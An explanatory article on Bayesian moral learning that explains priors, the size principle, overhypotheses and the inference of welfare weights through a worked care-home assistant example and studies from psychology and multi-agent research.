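# Bayesian moral learning in agents that revise their rules and check them for consistency

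## What Bayesian moral learning is

Bayesian moral learning is a way of acquiring moral rules from evidence. The learner, a person or a computer program, considers several candidate rules and gives each a probability. When it sees relevant evidence, such as an example, somebody's behaviour, a rebuke or a correction, it updates those probabilities using a fixed formula, Bayes' rule. Psychologists use the idea to explain how children learn morality, and computer scientists use it to build agents that can join a community whose rules nobody has written down for them.

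Both start with a learner who sees a few cases, each an unreliable guide, and must arrive at rules that cover cases it has never seen. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes this problem for a child. Adults seldom state abstract principles. Mostly the child watches them make decisions about particular people and is praised or punished for her own conduct, which gives her only indirect and noisy evidence of their moral views. Copying adults is of limited use, because a child who has copied her mother's generosity to one cousin still does not know what she owes a stranger.

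Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, set the same difficulty in a care home, where a new worker or a care robot has to find out where to walk and when anybody may change the television channel. A narrower version of that setting is enough to show the method at work. Suppose a care home installs an assistant, a program that talks to visitors and answers the telephone. It must learn when it may tell relatives about a resident's health, and nobody has given it a policy. It has three candidate rules:

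- Rule A: never tell relatives health details.
- Rule B: do not tell relatives health details unless the resident has agreed.
- Rule C: answer relatives' questions.

A and B are rivals as long as B permits disclosure once the resident has agreed. C is not a direct rival to B, and the home could have both, but they conflict when a relative asks about a resident who has not agreed.

### Rules, principles, judgements and norms

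A moral rule is a statement that forbids, requires or permits a kind of action in stated conditions. A principle is a more general moral consideration from which rules or judgements about many cases follow. For example, rule B could follow from the principle that people should control what others learn about their bodies. A judgement is a verdict that a particular action or case is right, wrong or permitted, such as that the nurse did nothing wrong on Tuesday. Some philosophers use "judgement" more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls allowed judgements at every level of generality, up to first principles. The narrower use suits a learner better, because verdicts on cases are a large part of its data.

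A norm is a rule that a community follows and enforces, whether or not it is morally right. The community enforces it through sanctions, which are visible responses to actions it disapproves of, such as a rebuke. To separate norms from morality as far as possible, Li and colleagues built simulated communities with 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, including queues that must zigzag and seats that only certain groups may use. These communities sanction a newcomer who stands in a straight line, even though nobody thinks morality requires a zigzag queue.

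### Bayes' rule in the care home

The candidate rules to which the learner gives some probability make up its hypothesis space. For the first calculation that space holds only A and B. The prior is the probability of a rule before the evidence at hand, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that rule holds, and the posterior is the probability of the rule after the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them:

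P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) / P(evidence)

The term on the left is the posterior. The numerator on the right is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of likelihood times prior over every rule in the hypothesis space. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

A nurse tells a resident's son his mother's test results, with the mother's consent. Colleagues are within earshot, and nobody objects. If the home's rule is A, the nurse has broken it, and silence is surprising but possible, because the colleagues may be busy or shy. The assistant puts the chance of silence under A at 0.2. If the rule is B, the nurse has done nothing wrong, and the assistant should expect silence. It puts the chance at 0.95, which leaves a little room for a colleague who objects by mistake. With no reason yet to prefer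 either rule, the assistant starts at even odds.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of silence | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.100 | 0.475 |
| Posterior after one such event | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Posterior after a second | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The first posterior for B is 0.475 divided by 0.575, or about 0.83. This becomes the prior for the next event, and the same calculation raises it to about 0.96. The ratio of the two likelihoods, here 4.75 to 1, determines how much each event shifts the odds. In a home where colleagues never object to anything, silence would be equally likely under both rules, so the assistant would learn nothing from it.

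The 0.96 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the second silence is independent evidence. If the same two shy colleagues were on shift both times, it is weaker evidence than the table assumes. The second assumption is that the answer is either A or B. A fourth candidate, that staff may tell relatives anything they like, makes silence just as likely as B does. Starting from equal priors on A, B and this fourth candidate, two silent events leave A at about 0.02 and the other two at about 0.49 each. The assistant has good evidence against A but none on whether consent matters, because it has never seen a nurse talk without consent.

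The even priors are also a convenience, since an assistant that runs on a large language model would start with a good deal of moral knowledge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that frontier models' rubrics for analysing moral cases captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in human-written rubrics. Such knowledge should help the assistant consider that consent might matter, but it helps much less with working out what this particular home does.

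Many philosophers think it is reasonable to assign probabilities to moral claims. In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril tested whether people's moral judgements satisfy finite additivity, the law that the probability of one or other of two incompatible claims is the sum of their separate probabilities. On the whole, degrees of moral judgement resembled degrees of belief more than degrees of desire. This makes the Bayesian picture more realistic as a description of how people judge, but it cannot show that a learner ought to reason this way.

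### Learning what people hold and learning what is right

So far "the rule is B" has meant that B is the home's norm, but it could also mean that B is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two corresponding senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense it is a code that some group or person accepts, and in the normative sense it is a code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. A learner can use Bayes' rule to infer either what the home's norm is or what is right. Because the arithmetic is the same, it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

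To learn what people hold, the assistant must assume that the norm affects how they act and react, so that staff mostly comply and tend to object to breaches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) make this assumption explicit in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents assume that everyone else may be following one shared set of norms while pursuing private goals, and treat the others as if they knew those norms for certain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this may be inaccurate, since the others may be unsure as well, but it means each agent doesn't have to work out what everybody believes about the norms, which would be much harder. The assumption that norms are shared would fail badly in a home where the day shift and the night shift follow different rules.

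To learn what is right, the assistant also needs a link between what people accept and what is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a care home's norm on this point is the right one, and that otherwise the other of the two candidate rules is right. After the first silence, it gives 0.83 to B as the home's norm, but only about 0.63 to B as the right rule (0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.17). After the second silence, the probability that B is right rises to about 0.68. It never exceeds 0.7, however many more silent colleagues the assistant observes, because their silence makes the assistant surer of the home's norm without changing its doubt about whether that norm is right.

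Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, makes a related demand of moral intuitions. Good intuitions must be learned from representative cases and with a good trainer, meaning feedback that fits the right values. For Greene, the right values are those that "we", the ultimate evaluators, hold. A builder who provides such feedback gets an assistant that agrees with the builder, but anyone who doubts the builder's values will still want an argument for them.

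This gap has appeared in a trained agent. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), an agent for autonomous vehicles was trained on feedback from human raters. The raters rewarded what looked heroic rather than what a utilitarian standard, which counts only outcomes, would favor, and the agent learned what the paper calls "a coherent but normatively incorrect objective". Calling the objective incorrect assumes the utilitarian standard, and someone who rejects utilitarianism could reply that the raters were right. Either way, the agent learned the raters' values, and whether that counts as success depends on whether the training was meant to find out what the raters value or what is right.

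Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally draw a similar contrast between two problems. The first is to predict the spread of judgements that a population would give on a moral question. The second, which they call the "moral norm problem", is to produce a judgement together with a valid derivation of it from the principles of a stated moral theory. ("Norm" here means a moral principle, not a community's enforced rule.) A system can solve either problem without solving the other. A tester can check whether a system has solved the second, but a solution does not show that the judgement is right, because the derivation can be valid and the theory false. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) keeps the questions apart by asking a model separately, about the same dilemma, whether it is right to report, whether people report, and whether the model itself would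 report.

Consensus is one kind of evidence that might help a learner get from the first question to the second. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that agreement can be evidence that a moral claim is universally true and not just true relative to some group, and their experiments indicate that people do reason this way. How much agreement should count depends on how it came about. If ten nurses each thought about consent and reached the same view, their agreement is better evidence than if all ten had heard the view from one manager.

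Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, points out that "learning" is a success term, since nobody learns something false. A theory of moral learning therefore needs a standard of success, which seems to require choosing a moral theory and so crossing the divide David Hume drew between what is and what ought to be. Railton avoids this by using criteria that rival theories share. Moral thinking should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of appeals to special authority. It should guide thought and action, and it should treat harm and benefit to those affected as directly relevant. A builder can check a learner against these criteria without knowing the right answer. But the criteria don't determine that answer, because thoughtful defenders of rule A and rule B could both meet all of them.

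In the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer how much weight other people give to various moral principles. A second procedure then sets the learner's own weights, pulling them towards those of the people the learner values and towards its own attachments. This procedure maximises a preference over values and does not estimate a moral truth, so the model describes how people come by their values and leaves open whether those values are right.

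### Where the ideas come from

In psychology, the work grew out of a dispute about whether people's moral distinctions come from emotion or from an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed Bayesian learning as an alternative to both in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, and Nichols (2021) extended it in *Rational rules* into a general account of how people acquire rules by ordinary statistical inference. Research on multi-agent systems, where several artificial agents act in one environment, supplies working learners and tests of them. In one such test, NormGym, the strongest language model finished its task without breaking the hidden norm in only 55.3% of episodes, and models made poor use of sanctions that fell on others. Moral philosophy contributes the theory of reflective equilibrium, a state in which principles and judgements have come to fit each other through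 mutual adjustment. Consistency matters from the start in this theory, which concerns what a person has reason to accept, whereas the other two bodies of work mostly concern what people hold.

### Why consistency is a separate demand

A learner's rules are accurate if they match something outside them, such as the home's norm or what is right, and consistent if they fit with one another. An assistant that adopts rule A and refuses every relative, whatever the resident wants, may be perfectly consistent, but if the correct rule is B, it is wrong every time a resident has agreed. Critics of reflective equilibrium argue that a set of beliefs in equilibrium may likewise be "coherent fiction", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and that somebody who begins with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might still hold it at the end. Defenders answer that views which have survived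 wide reflection are typically at least more credible than views nobody has examined. That is plausible, but it makes coherence a reason for some confidence, not a guarantee of accuracy.

A learner can also judge nearly every individual case correctly and still hold rules that cannot all be right. Kierans and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nunes and colleagues that gave language models two questionnaires, one on abstract moral values and one on concrete violations. The models answered each questionnaire consistently, but their answers to one conflicted with their answers to the other. A test that scored either questionnaire alone would have missed the conflict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions, before anyone has chosen which values a system should match.

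Checking for consistency can also change a person's moral view without new testimony about the rules. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of Americans who rejected same-sex relationships and then found out that a son or daughter they loved was gay. They noticed that they could not consistently respect their own child's relationship and condemn all the others like it. Many resolved the conflict by accepting gay people generally, though the conflict alone did not require this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that a father in the same position could also restore consistency by loving his child less.

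## Choosing candidate rules and learning their scope from examples

The care-home assistant began with its candidate rules already written out. The choice of candidates limits what the assistant can learn, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among candidates already in the hypothesis space. So before any evidence arrives, a builder has to decide what form the rules take and how to spread the prior over them.

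### The form of a rule

As a logical formula, rule B would read roughly "for every resident and every relative, if a member of staff tells the relative about the resident's health without the resident's agreement, the act breaks the rule." A computer can apply this formula to any fully described event and get a definite answer. It can also count the kinds of event the formula forbids, which matters for learning from examples, and search for conflicts with other formulas. But somebody must define every term exactly. For example, they must decide whether a resident agreed if she nodded when the nurse mentioned her son.

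A default with exceptions is a general rule plus the cases where it doesn't apply. For example, telling is normally forbidden, but it is allowed if the resident has agreed. The builder can add an exception for emergencies later without changing the rest. This suits the way people teach rules, since parents tell children not to lie, cheat or steal but, as May points out, rarely spell out the exceptions. However, one new fact can overturn a verdict, so the program has to check whether it has looked for all the relevant facts. It also needs an order of priority for cases where two exceptions support different verdicts.

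With numerical weights, the program gives privacy one number and a relative's need to know another, then compares the totals. A slightly wrong weight changes the verdict only in close cases. But no finite weight can ban an action outright, because a large enough benefit on the other side will outweigh it. The next section covers how to learn these weights.

A rule written in ordinary English is easiest for the care home's manager to read and correct, and a language model can use it directly. But its scope is less certain. Two models, or the same model on two occasions, may classify the news that a resident slept badly differently under "health details", which leaves the program without a fixed set of forbidden events to count. A workable compromise is to keep the sentence for people and a formula for the calculations, and to check that the two agree on test cases.

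Whatever form the rules take, the builder must decide what happens when none applies. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, ran learning experiments on when people assume they are free to do what no rule prohibits. Nichols thinks people can learn this principle of liberty from how others teach them. If a helpful teacher lists only prohibitions, a pupil can reasonably infer that everything else is allowed. For an assistant that handles medical information, it seems safer to do the opposite and ask before disclosing anything that no rule covers.

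### A prior that favours short rules

A grammar of rules is a set of instructions for building every rule in the hypothesis space out of parts. If each instruction has a probability, the grammar also defines a prior over the rules. In a toy grammar for the care home, every rule begins "do not tell relatives health details". The rule then either ends or gains an exception, each with probability 1/2, and this step repeats after every exception. Each exception is equally likely to be any of four conditions: the resident has agreed, there is an emergency, a doctor approves, or the relative is the resident's legal guardian.

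The prior of a rule is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it:

- Rule A, with no exceptions: 1/2 = 0.5
- Rule B, with one exception: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.0625
- Rule B followed by an exception for emergencies: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.008

Each exception divides the prior by eight, so A starts 8 to 1 ahead of B. Evidence can overcome this lead. The colleagues' two silences favoured B by 4.75 × 4.75, or about 23 to 1, so starting from the grammar's prior, the assistant would end up favouring B by a little under 3 to 1.

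Without some penalty on length, a learner could fit any evidence perfectly by adding an exception to its rule for every awkward case, but the rule would not help it judge new cases. The size of each rule's penalty depends on the grammar's vocabulary. If the grammar had a single term for "tell without the resident's agreement", B would be as short as A and would no longer receive a larger penalty. A moral rule is also not more likely to be right just because it is short. Anyone who builds a learner with this kind of prior should try more than one vocabulary and check how much the posterior changes.

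### Letting a language model propose rules

Even a modest grammar generates far more rules than a computer can score. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, addressed this problem in video games whose rules the player must discover. Their learner represents each theory of a game as a small program, and its prior favours theories with fewer rules. A game with only five objects allows more than 10²⁰ theories, and the learner keeps 20 at a time. It repeatedly resamples these in proportion to their posterior probability, so improbable theories tend to drop out, and then tries changing one rule in a surviving theory.

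A language model helps choose the changes to the learner's theory. Suppose a previous player has left the advice that yellow kills you. The language model answers multiple-choice questions about what yellow objects do, and the learner averages those answers with its ordinary proposals so that a rule the language model overlooks can still be proposed. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to score the altered theory, combining the theory's prior, how well it predicts what happened in the game, and how likely a player who believed it would be to give that advice. In experiments with 120 people and simulations across ten games, advice helped both human players and the program learn faster.

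The same division of labour would work in the care home. If the manager remarks that staff never discuss test results with a certain nephew, a language model might generate one rule about nephews, another about test results, and a third about relatives the resident has not named. Most of these will be wrong, but that does little harm as long as the agent uses evidence to choose among them.

Colas and colleagues accept a change with a probability equal to the new theory's posterior divided by the old one's, or with certainty if the new one's is higher. This formula is correct when the learner is as likely to propose a change as to propose its reversal. A language model that proposes some rules far more often than others breaks this symmetry, and unless the builder corrects for it, those rules end up with more probability than the prior and the evidence justify. A rule that neither the grammar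 nor the language model ever produces stays at probability zero, and that problem needs separate treatment.

### The size principle

A friend secretly rolls a die that has either four or eight sides, and reports 1, 4, 1 and 2. Either die could produce these numbers, but each number has a probability of 1/4 with four sides and 1/8 with eight, so the four rolls together favour the four-sided die by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Nichols uses this example to introduce the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support. Fu (2023) discusses the example at length in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*

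The principle carries over to moral rules if a teacher draws examples from what the rule forbids. Let a rule forbid N kinds of event, each equally likely to serve as an example. The probability of any one example is then 1/N if the rule forbids it and 0 if it does not, and the likelihood of n independent examples is (1/N)ⁿ. For a narrow and a broad rule that both forbid all the examples, the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow one is

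(N of the broad rule / N of the narrow rule)ⁿ

Suppose the care home's records distinguish ten kinds of disclosure to relatives, six of which the resident has not agreed to. Rule A forbids all ten and rule B forbids only those six. The manager gives the assistant five examples of what staff must not do, all of them disclosures the resident had not agreed to. The likelihood ratio is (10/6)⁵, or about 13 to 1 in favour of B. One such example would give less than 2 to 1, and ten would give about 165 to 1.

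If A and B start at even odds, the five examples raise the probability of B to 0.93. If they start from the grammar's prior, which favoured A by 8 to 1, B ends up ahead by only 1.6 to 1. None of the examples showed a permitted disclosure, so the assistant based its conclusion on the absence of cases it would have expected under A. One forbidden example in which the resident had agreed would rule out B, unless the likelihood allows for mistakes by the manager.

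On its own, the principle favours rules that are too narrow. If the manager's five examples were all of different kinds, a rule that forbids exactly those five kinds would beat B by (6/5)⁵, or about 2.5 to 1. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, note this problem, which Xu and Tenenbaum had raised about word learning. If every logically possible hypothesis has the same prior, the one that contains only the examples always wins, and the learner never generalises. A simplicity prior helps, because a list of five kinds of event is longer than "unless the resident has agreed".

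The most serious objection is that the 13 to 1 ratio depends on how the examples reached the learner. If the manager goes through Monday's disclosures in order and marks each one that breaks the rule, and no resident happened to have agreed to anything that day, the ratio is 1 to 1. The rule had no influence on which disclosures came up, so both rules make the five marks equally likely. Or the manager might pass on only the disclosures that led to complaints. Residents seldom complain about a disclosure they agreed to, so the examples would be disclosures made without agreement, whichever rule the home has.

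Ransom (2019) describes the general risk that a reasoner who makes strong assumptions about how another person chose the data will jump to the wrong conclusion if those assumptions are wrong. Here the builder can easily address this risk by also asking the manager for examples of permitted disclosures. An example that a resident had agreed to would rule out A, however the manager chose the example.

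### Why people read rules as forbidding acts

Most everyday moral rules forbid a person from doing something but do not require her to prevent others from doing it. A rule against breaking promises covers only the promises she breaks herself. A wider rule, requiring everyone to minimize the total number of broken promises, would also count against her own breaches, so examples of those breaches fit both rules. Why do people settle on the narrower one?

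In 2016, Nichols and colleagues used the size principle, which favors the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples, to explain how children learn act-based rules. An act-based rule is narrower because it covers only a person's own breaches, which are a subset of all breaches, and nearly all the examples children hear are of things they themselves should or should not do. May notes that Nichols gives a similar explanation for the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm.

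In the experiments described in *Learning social rules*, a blog post about the paper, participants saw examples of rule violations and then judged new cases. When the examples had the form "X did A, which caused outcome C", participants also counted other harmful acts as violations. They counted failures to prevent the outcome only if the examples had included such failures.

This result means that a builder who uses narrow examples risks teaching an assistant too narrow a rule. If all the manager's examples are of staff who told a relative something, the assistant will infer that the rule covers only telling, and it will find nothing wrong with leaving a resident's chart open on a screen that visitors can read. *Learning social rules* (2016) objects to the account for much the same reason. Narrow learning makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for legal ones, but a person can ask what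 a moral rule is for and then extend or correct it to serve that purpose, a step the size principle does not include. If the privacy rule exists so that residents control who knows about their health, the open chart defeats that purpose just as gossip does.

May adds that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and missed apologies, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols can accept this, because on his account a learner who sees examples of forbidden omissions should widen the rule. It is unclear whether children see enough of these examples to learn all the wide rules they end up with.

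### Overhypotheses

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 experiments read a rule as act-based after a single example of a violation, in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle alone has trouble explaining this, because one example shifts the odds only by the ratio of the two rules' sizes. Either participants thought the wider rule covered far more events, or they already expected rules to be about acts.

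Ayars and Nichols favour prior expectation, and they explain it by an overhypothesis, a belief about what a whole class of hypotheses is usually like. Most of the rules people learn are act-based, so people come to expect the same of the next one. Three studies tested whether such expectations respond to evidence:

- In the first, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also prohibited allowing it. Those who had learned the second sort were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome.
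- In the second, participants learned either one or three rules of that wider sort. Three had more effect than one.
- In the third, participants read examples of laws that punish only deliberate acts or of laws that punish accidents too. Those who had read about the stricter laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

An assistant can form overhypotheses by applying the same arithmetic one level up. Suppose it starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the share of the home's rules that make an exception when the resident agrees. The probability that the next rule has the exception is then 1/2. After k rules that all have it, the probability rises to (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 0.67 after one rule and 0.8 after three. If the home's rules on photographs, visits and help with bathing all have this exception, the assistant should favour B over A by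 4 to 1 before it sees any examples about health details.

These studies show that people's expectations about new rules depend on the rules they have recently learned. It is less certain that the original bias towards acts arose the same way in childhood, since somebody born with that bias could also revise it after seeing three exceptions. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that the bias might come from experience.

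### Testing the size principle on who a rule covers

A rule's scope also includes the people it binds. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island of about 100 creatures, usually from two invented groups. About 35% of each group wore an item of clothing, such as a ribbon. Participants watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers from one group as breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from outside that group was breaking it too. The group in the examples made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the island's population. A second study tested 120 children aged five to eight on the 20% and 80% versions.

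Let β be the group's share of the island's population. A rule for that group alone covers β times as many people as a rule for everyone, so four examples favour it by a factor of (1/β)⁴. With equal priors, the probability that the rule covers everyone is β⁴/(1 + β⁴). The table compares this prediction with the share of judgements that extended the rule beyond the group.

| Group's share of the island | Bayesian prediction | Adults | Children |
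|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | not tested |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | not tested |

Adults' responses differed between the two versions in the predicted direction, and so did those of seven- and eight-year-olds. These children confined the rule to the sampled group in 33% of trials when that group was a small minority and in 18% when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody in both versions.

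People were also more inclusive than the model in every condition. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior for inclusive rules, which may itself be an overhypothesis. But no single prior fits the adults' answers. If the share of adults who extended the rule reflects the posterior, the prior odds for an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition and only about 2 to 1 in the 80% condition.

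The model fits better with even priors and a heavy discount on the evidence. If the four examples count for only about 0.6 of one independent example, the model predicts 0.28, 0.40 and 0.47 for the three conditions with two groups, very close to the adults' responses. The adults may have doubted that the four rule-breakers had been picked at random, though a fair amount of guessing would flatten the results similarly. The discount does not explain the result for the island with only one group, where the model still predicts 0.50.

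The assistant would benefit from some caution of this kind. If agency nurses are a fifth of the staff but happen to appear in all the manager's examples, a learner with equal priors and full trust in the size principle would conclude that the privacy rule applies only to agency nurses.

### Learning a new rule from corrections

A learner can also act first and then find out whether the choice was correct. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) presents two experiments in which people learned unfamiliar rules this way. Participants imagined that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and that they could save only one group. Each group was shown as a die with silhouettes of people inside the spots. In one condition the rule was to save the group on the die with fewer spots, and in another it was to save the group on the die with more. During 30 learning trials, both groups contained the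 same number of people, and participants in these two conditions read after each choice whether it was correct. Control participants received no feedback. Everyone then made 20 further choices without feedback.

In the first experiment, 130 participants learned the rules well and kept using them once the feedback stopped. Those who had learned to choose fewer spots did so in 94% of learning trials and 97% of later ones. The second experiment, with 240 new participants, made one group larger in the later trials. When the larger group also had fewer spots, participants who had learned to choose fewer spots saved it 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group and 66% for participants who had learned the opposite rule.

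*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* interprets this as flexibility, with people following a learned rule until it conflicts with saving more lives. The rule still had some influence, since 66% is well below 89%, and the people who had followed it most consistently during learning were the least likely to abandon it. The size principle suggests another reading. Every correction came from a case with equal numbers, so the narrowest rule that fits is "when the numbers are equal, save the group with more spots". A participant who had learned that rule could later save the larger group without breaking it. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two readings, but someone building an agent can do so by including unequal cases among the corrections.

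### Nativists, emotions and doubts about Bayesian minds

All these models depend on hypotheses that somebody chose by hand, such as the two in the island model. The care home's calculation also depends on dividing disclosures into ten kinds. If the four kinds with agreement had counted as one, A would cover seven kinds, and the manager's five examples would favour B by about 2 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. The size principle doesn't determine which division is right. A builder can make the choice less arbitrary by weighting each kind of event by how often it would come up as an example, but that requires data.

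Nativists, who think that much of morality is innate, take this objection further. They argue that a learner needs concepts such as agent, intention and cause to consider an act-based rule at all, and that the statistics do not supply these concepts. They also argue from the poverty of the stimulus, since children end up with subtle distinctions that nobody seems to teach them, for instance about the duty to rescue or unreasonable risk.

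According to May, Nichols replies that the stimulus is not so poor, because recorded conversations with children contain enough evidence for a statistical learner to infer the basic rules and whether they cover acts or outcomes. This reply is strongest for the distinctions that Nichols and colleagues have modelled, but it doesn't explain where the concepts come from. Showing that children could learn a distinction from examples also does not show that they do. Heyes thinks researchers on moral learning are ideally placed to find out what nature and nurture each contribute.

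May also asks why the dispute matters, since either side could explain act-based rules by their usefulness for cooperation. Nichols answers in part that a learned morality, unlike a fixed moral grammar, can change when people encounter different evidence.

Emotion-based accounts explain the same distinctions differently. Most people think it is permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of it to save five. These accounts attribute the difference to the stronger emotional reaction that pushing someone provokes. In two experiments reported in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) minimized the dilemmas' emotional force, and participants still drew a parallel distinction.

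Work with children supports the same conclusion. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) asked seven-year-olds about unfamiliar actions that harmed nobody. The children became more likely to call an action wrong after adults told them it was disgusting or made people angry, but not after the experimenters made the children feel disgusted. Testimony that appealed to a principle had an even stronger effect. These results count against the view that emotion alone determines which actions people judge wrong. They don't show that emotion is unimportant, and Nichols himself holds that normal moral thought needs it.

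Nichols also rejects the idea that children learn moral rules through reward and punishment, as a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner, because parents can tell them the rules. May thinks children learn in both ways. For example, they hear that lying is wrong, and then discover that nobody punishes white lies.

Fu doubts that people learn moral rules by Bayesian inference at all. People may treat moral rules quite differently from a rule about ribbons. Infants of 17 months already expect members of a group to support one another, whereas the five- and six-year-olds on the island ignored the statistics when they judged individual cases. And evidence against a belief that is part of someone's self-image, as moral beliefs often are, may make the person hold it more firmly.

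Fu also cites the experiment in which most people judge that Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment breaks a law of probability, but it has little bearing on the size principle, which concerns how well rival hypotheses predict the evidence.

A modeller can accommodate some of these failings. Frank (2013) discusses three models of non-moral rule learning built on the size principle. The simplest always learned the correct rule, and the second added a parameter for memory noise to make quantitative predictions about real learners. Adding such parameters is risky because enough of them will fit almost any behaviour.

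Fu's objections are stronger against Nichols's claim that people do acquire moral distinctions by rational inference than against the weaker claim that they could. Someone building an assistant needs only the weaker claim, because an assistant can follow Bayes' rule whether or not people do. But the assistant gets its examples from people, and a manager who takes pride in the home's old policy may keep marking disclosures as forbidden long after the staff have stopped following it.

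## Learning how much weight each moral principle carries

Rules A and B each either allow or forbid every disclosure. Staff also make choices that neither rule settles, such as how far a daughter's worry should count against her mother's embarrassment. To make these choices as staff do, an assistant has to learn numerical weights as well as rules. The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infers such weights from the choices other people make when one person's interests conflict with another's.

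### From welfare to choices

The model begins with a selfish chooser, whose utility (the number she tries to make as large as possible) is simply her own welfare. It then adds the welfare of everybody else:

utility = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × Σ (aⱼ × welfare of person j)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the other people". The number c, from 0 to 1, measures how much the chooser cares about others in general, and aⱼ measures how much she cares about person j.

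A learner could try to estimate every aⱼ separately. In a society of 20 people that would take 380 numbers, and none of them would help with a newcomer. The model derives them instead from six principles, each of which gives a reason to count somebody's welfare:

- Self: the chooser herself. The weight on this principle fixes c, which is 1 minus that weight.
- Kin: her relatives.
- In-group: people who share her nationality, religion or some other affiliation that her culture treats as morally relevant.
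- All people: everybody else, whoever they are.
- Direct reciprocity: particular people with whom she has a cooperative relationship, such as friends and neighbours.
- Indirect reciprocity: members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends.

How much she cares about person j is then

aⱼ = φⱼ + the sum of the weights of all the principles that cover person j

The term φⱼ is an attachment, meaning any feeling about that person that the principles do not account for. It is zero for most people. Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on in-group, 0.1 on all people and the rest on herself. A sister in the same group counts for 0.6 and a foreign stranger for 0.1. A niece born tomorrow will also count for 0.6, and an observer can know this without seeing any decisions about the niece.

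People do not always choose the option they value most, so the model gives each option a probability:

P(option) = exp(β × expected utility of that option) / Σ exp(β × expected utility of each option)

An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The number β measures how reliably the chooser picks the best option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is large.

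Suppose a nurse in the care home must decide whether to tell a daughter that her mother fell, and the mother has not agreed to this. Telling would raise the daughter's welfare by 6 units and lower the mother's by 4. If the nurse gives the mother's welfare a weight of w and the daughter's 1 − w, telling has a utility of 6 − 10w and saying nothing has a utility of 0. The assistant considers two values of w and sets β to 1.

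| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of telling | 1 | −2 |
| Probability that the nurse says nothing | 0.27 | 0.88 |

If the nurse says nothing, the odds that she gives the mother's welfare a weight of 0.8 increase by a factor of about 3.3. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

The calculation assumes that the 6, the 4 and β are known. A nurse who thinks the daughter would gain very little might say nothing even at w = 0.5. A hurried nurse with a weight of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 makes this choice with the same probabilities as a careful nurse with a weight of 0.7 and a β of 1. An observer can tell haste from a difference in values only by seeing choices in a range of cases with different stakes.

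The basic model does not include rules that forbid an action outright, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch an extension that subtracts a penalty for breaking such a rule.

### Inferring individual and group weights together

The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from choices, taking the likelihood of each choice from the formula above. It can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but not who has a reciprocal relationship. It therefore sums over the possible patterns of reciprocity, using a prior that favours patterns in which few pairs have a direct relationship.

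The model is hierarchical because its prior treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the average of that person's group. The learner does not know this average beforehand, so it infers the average and the individual weights together. Each person's choices therefore inform its estimate of the group's average, which in turn informs its estimate of each member's weights. The learner's belief about the group's average is an overhypothesis about people, just as the assistant's belief about exceptions for consent was an overhypothesis about rules.

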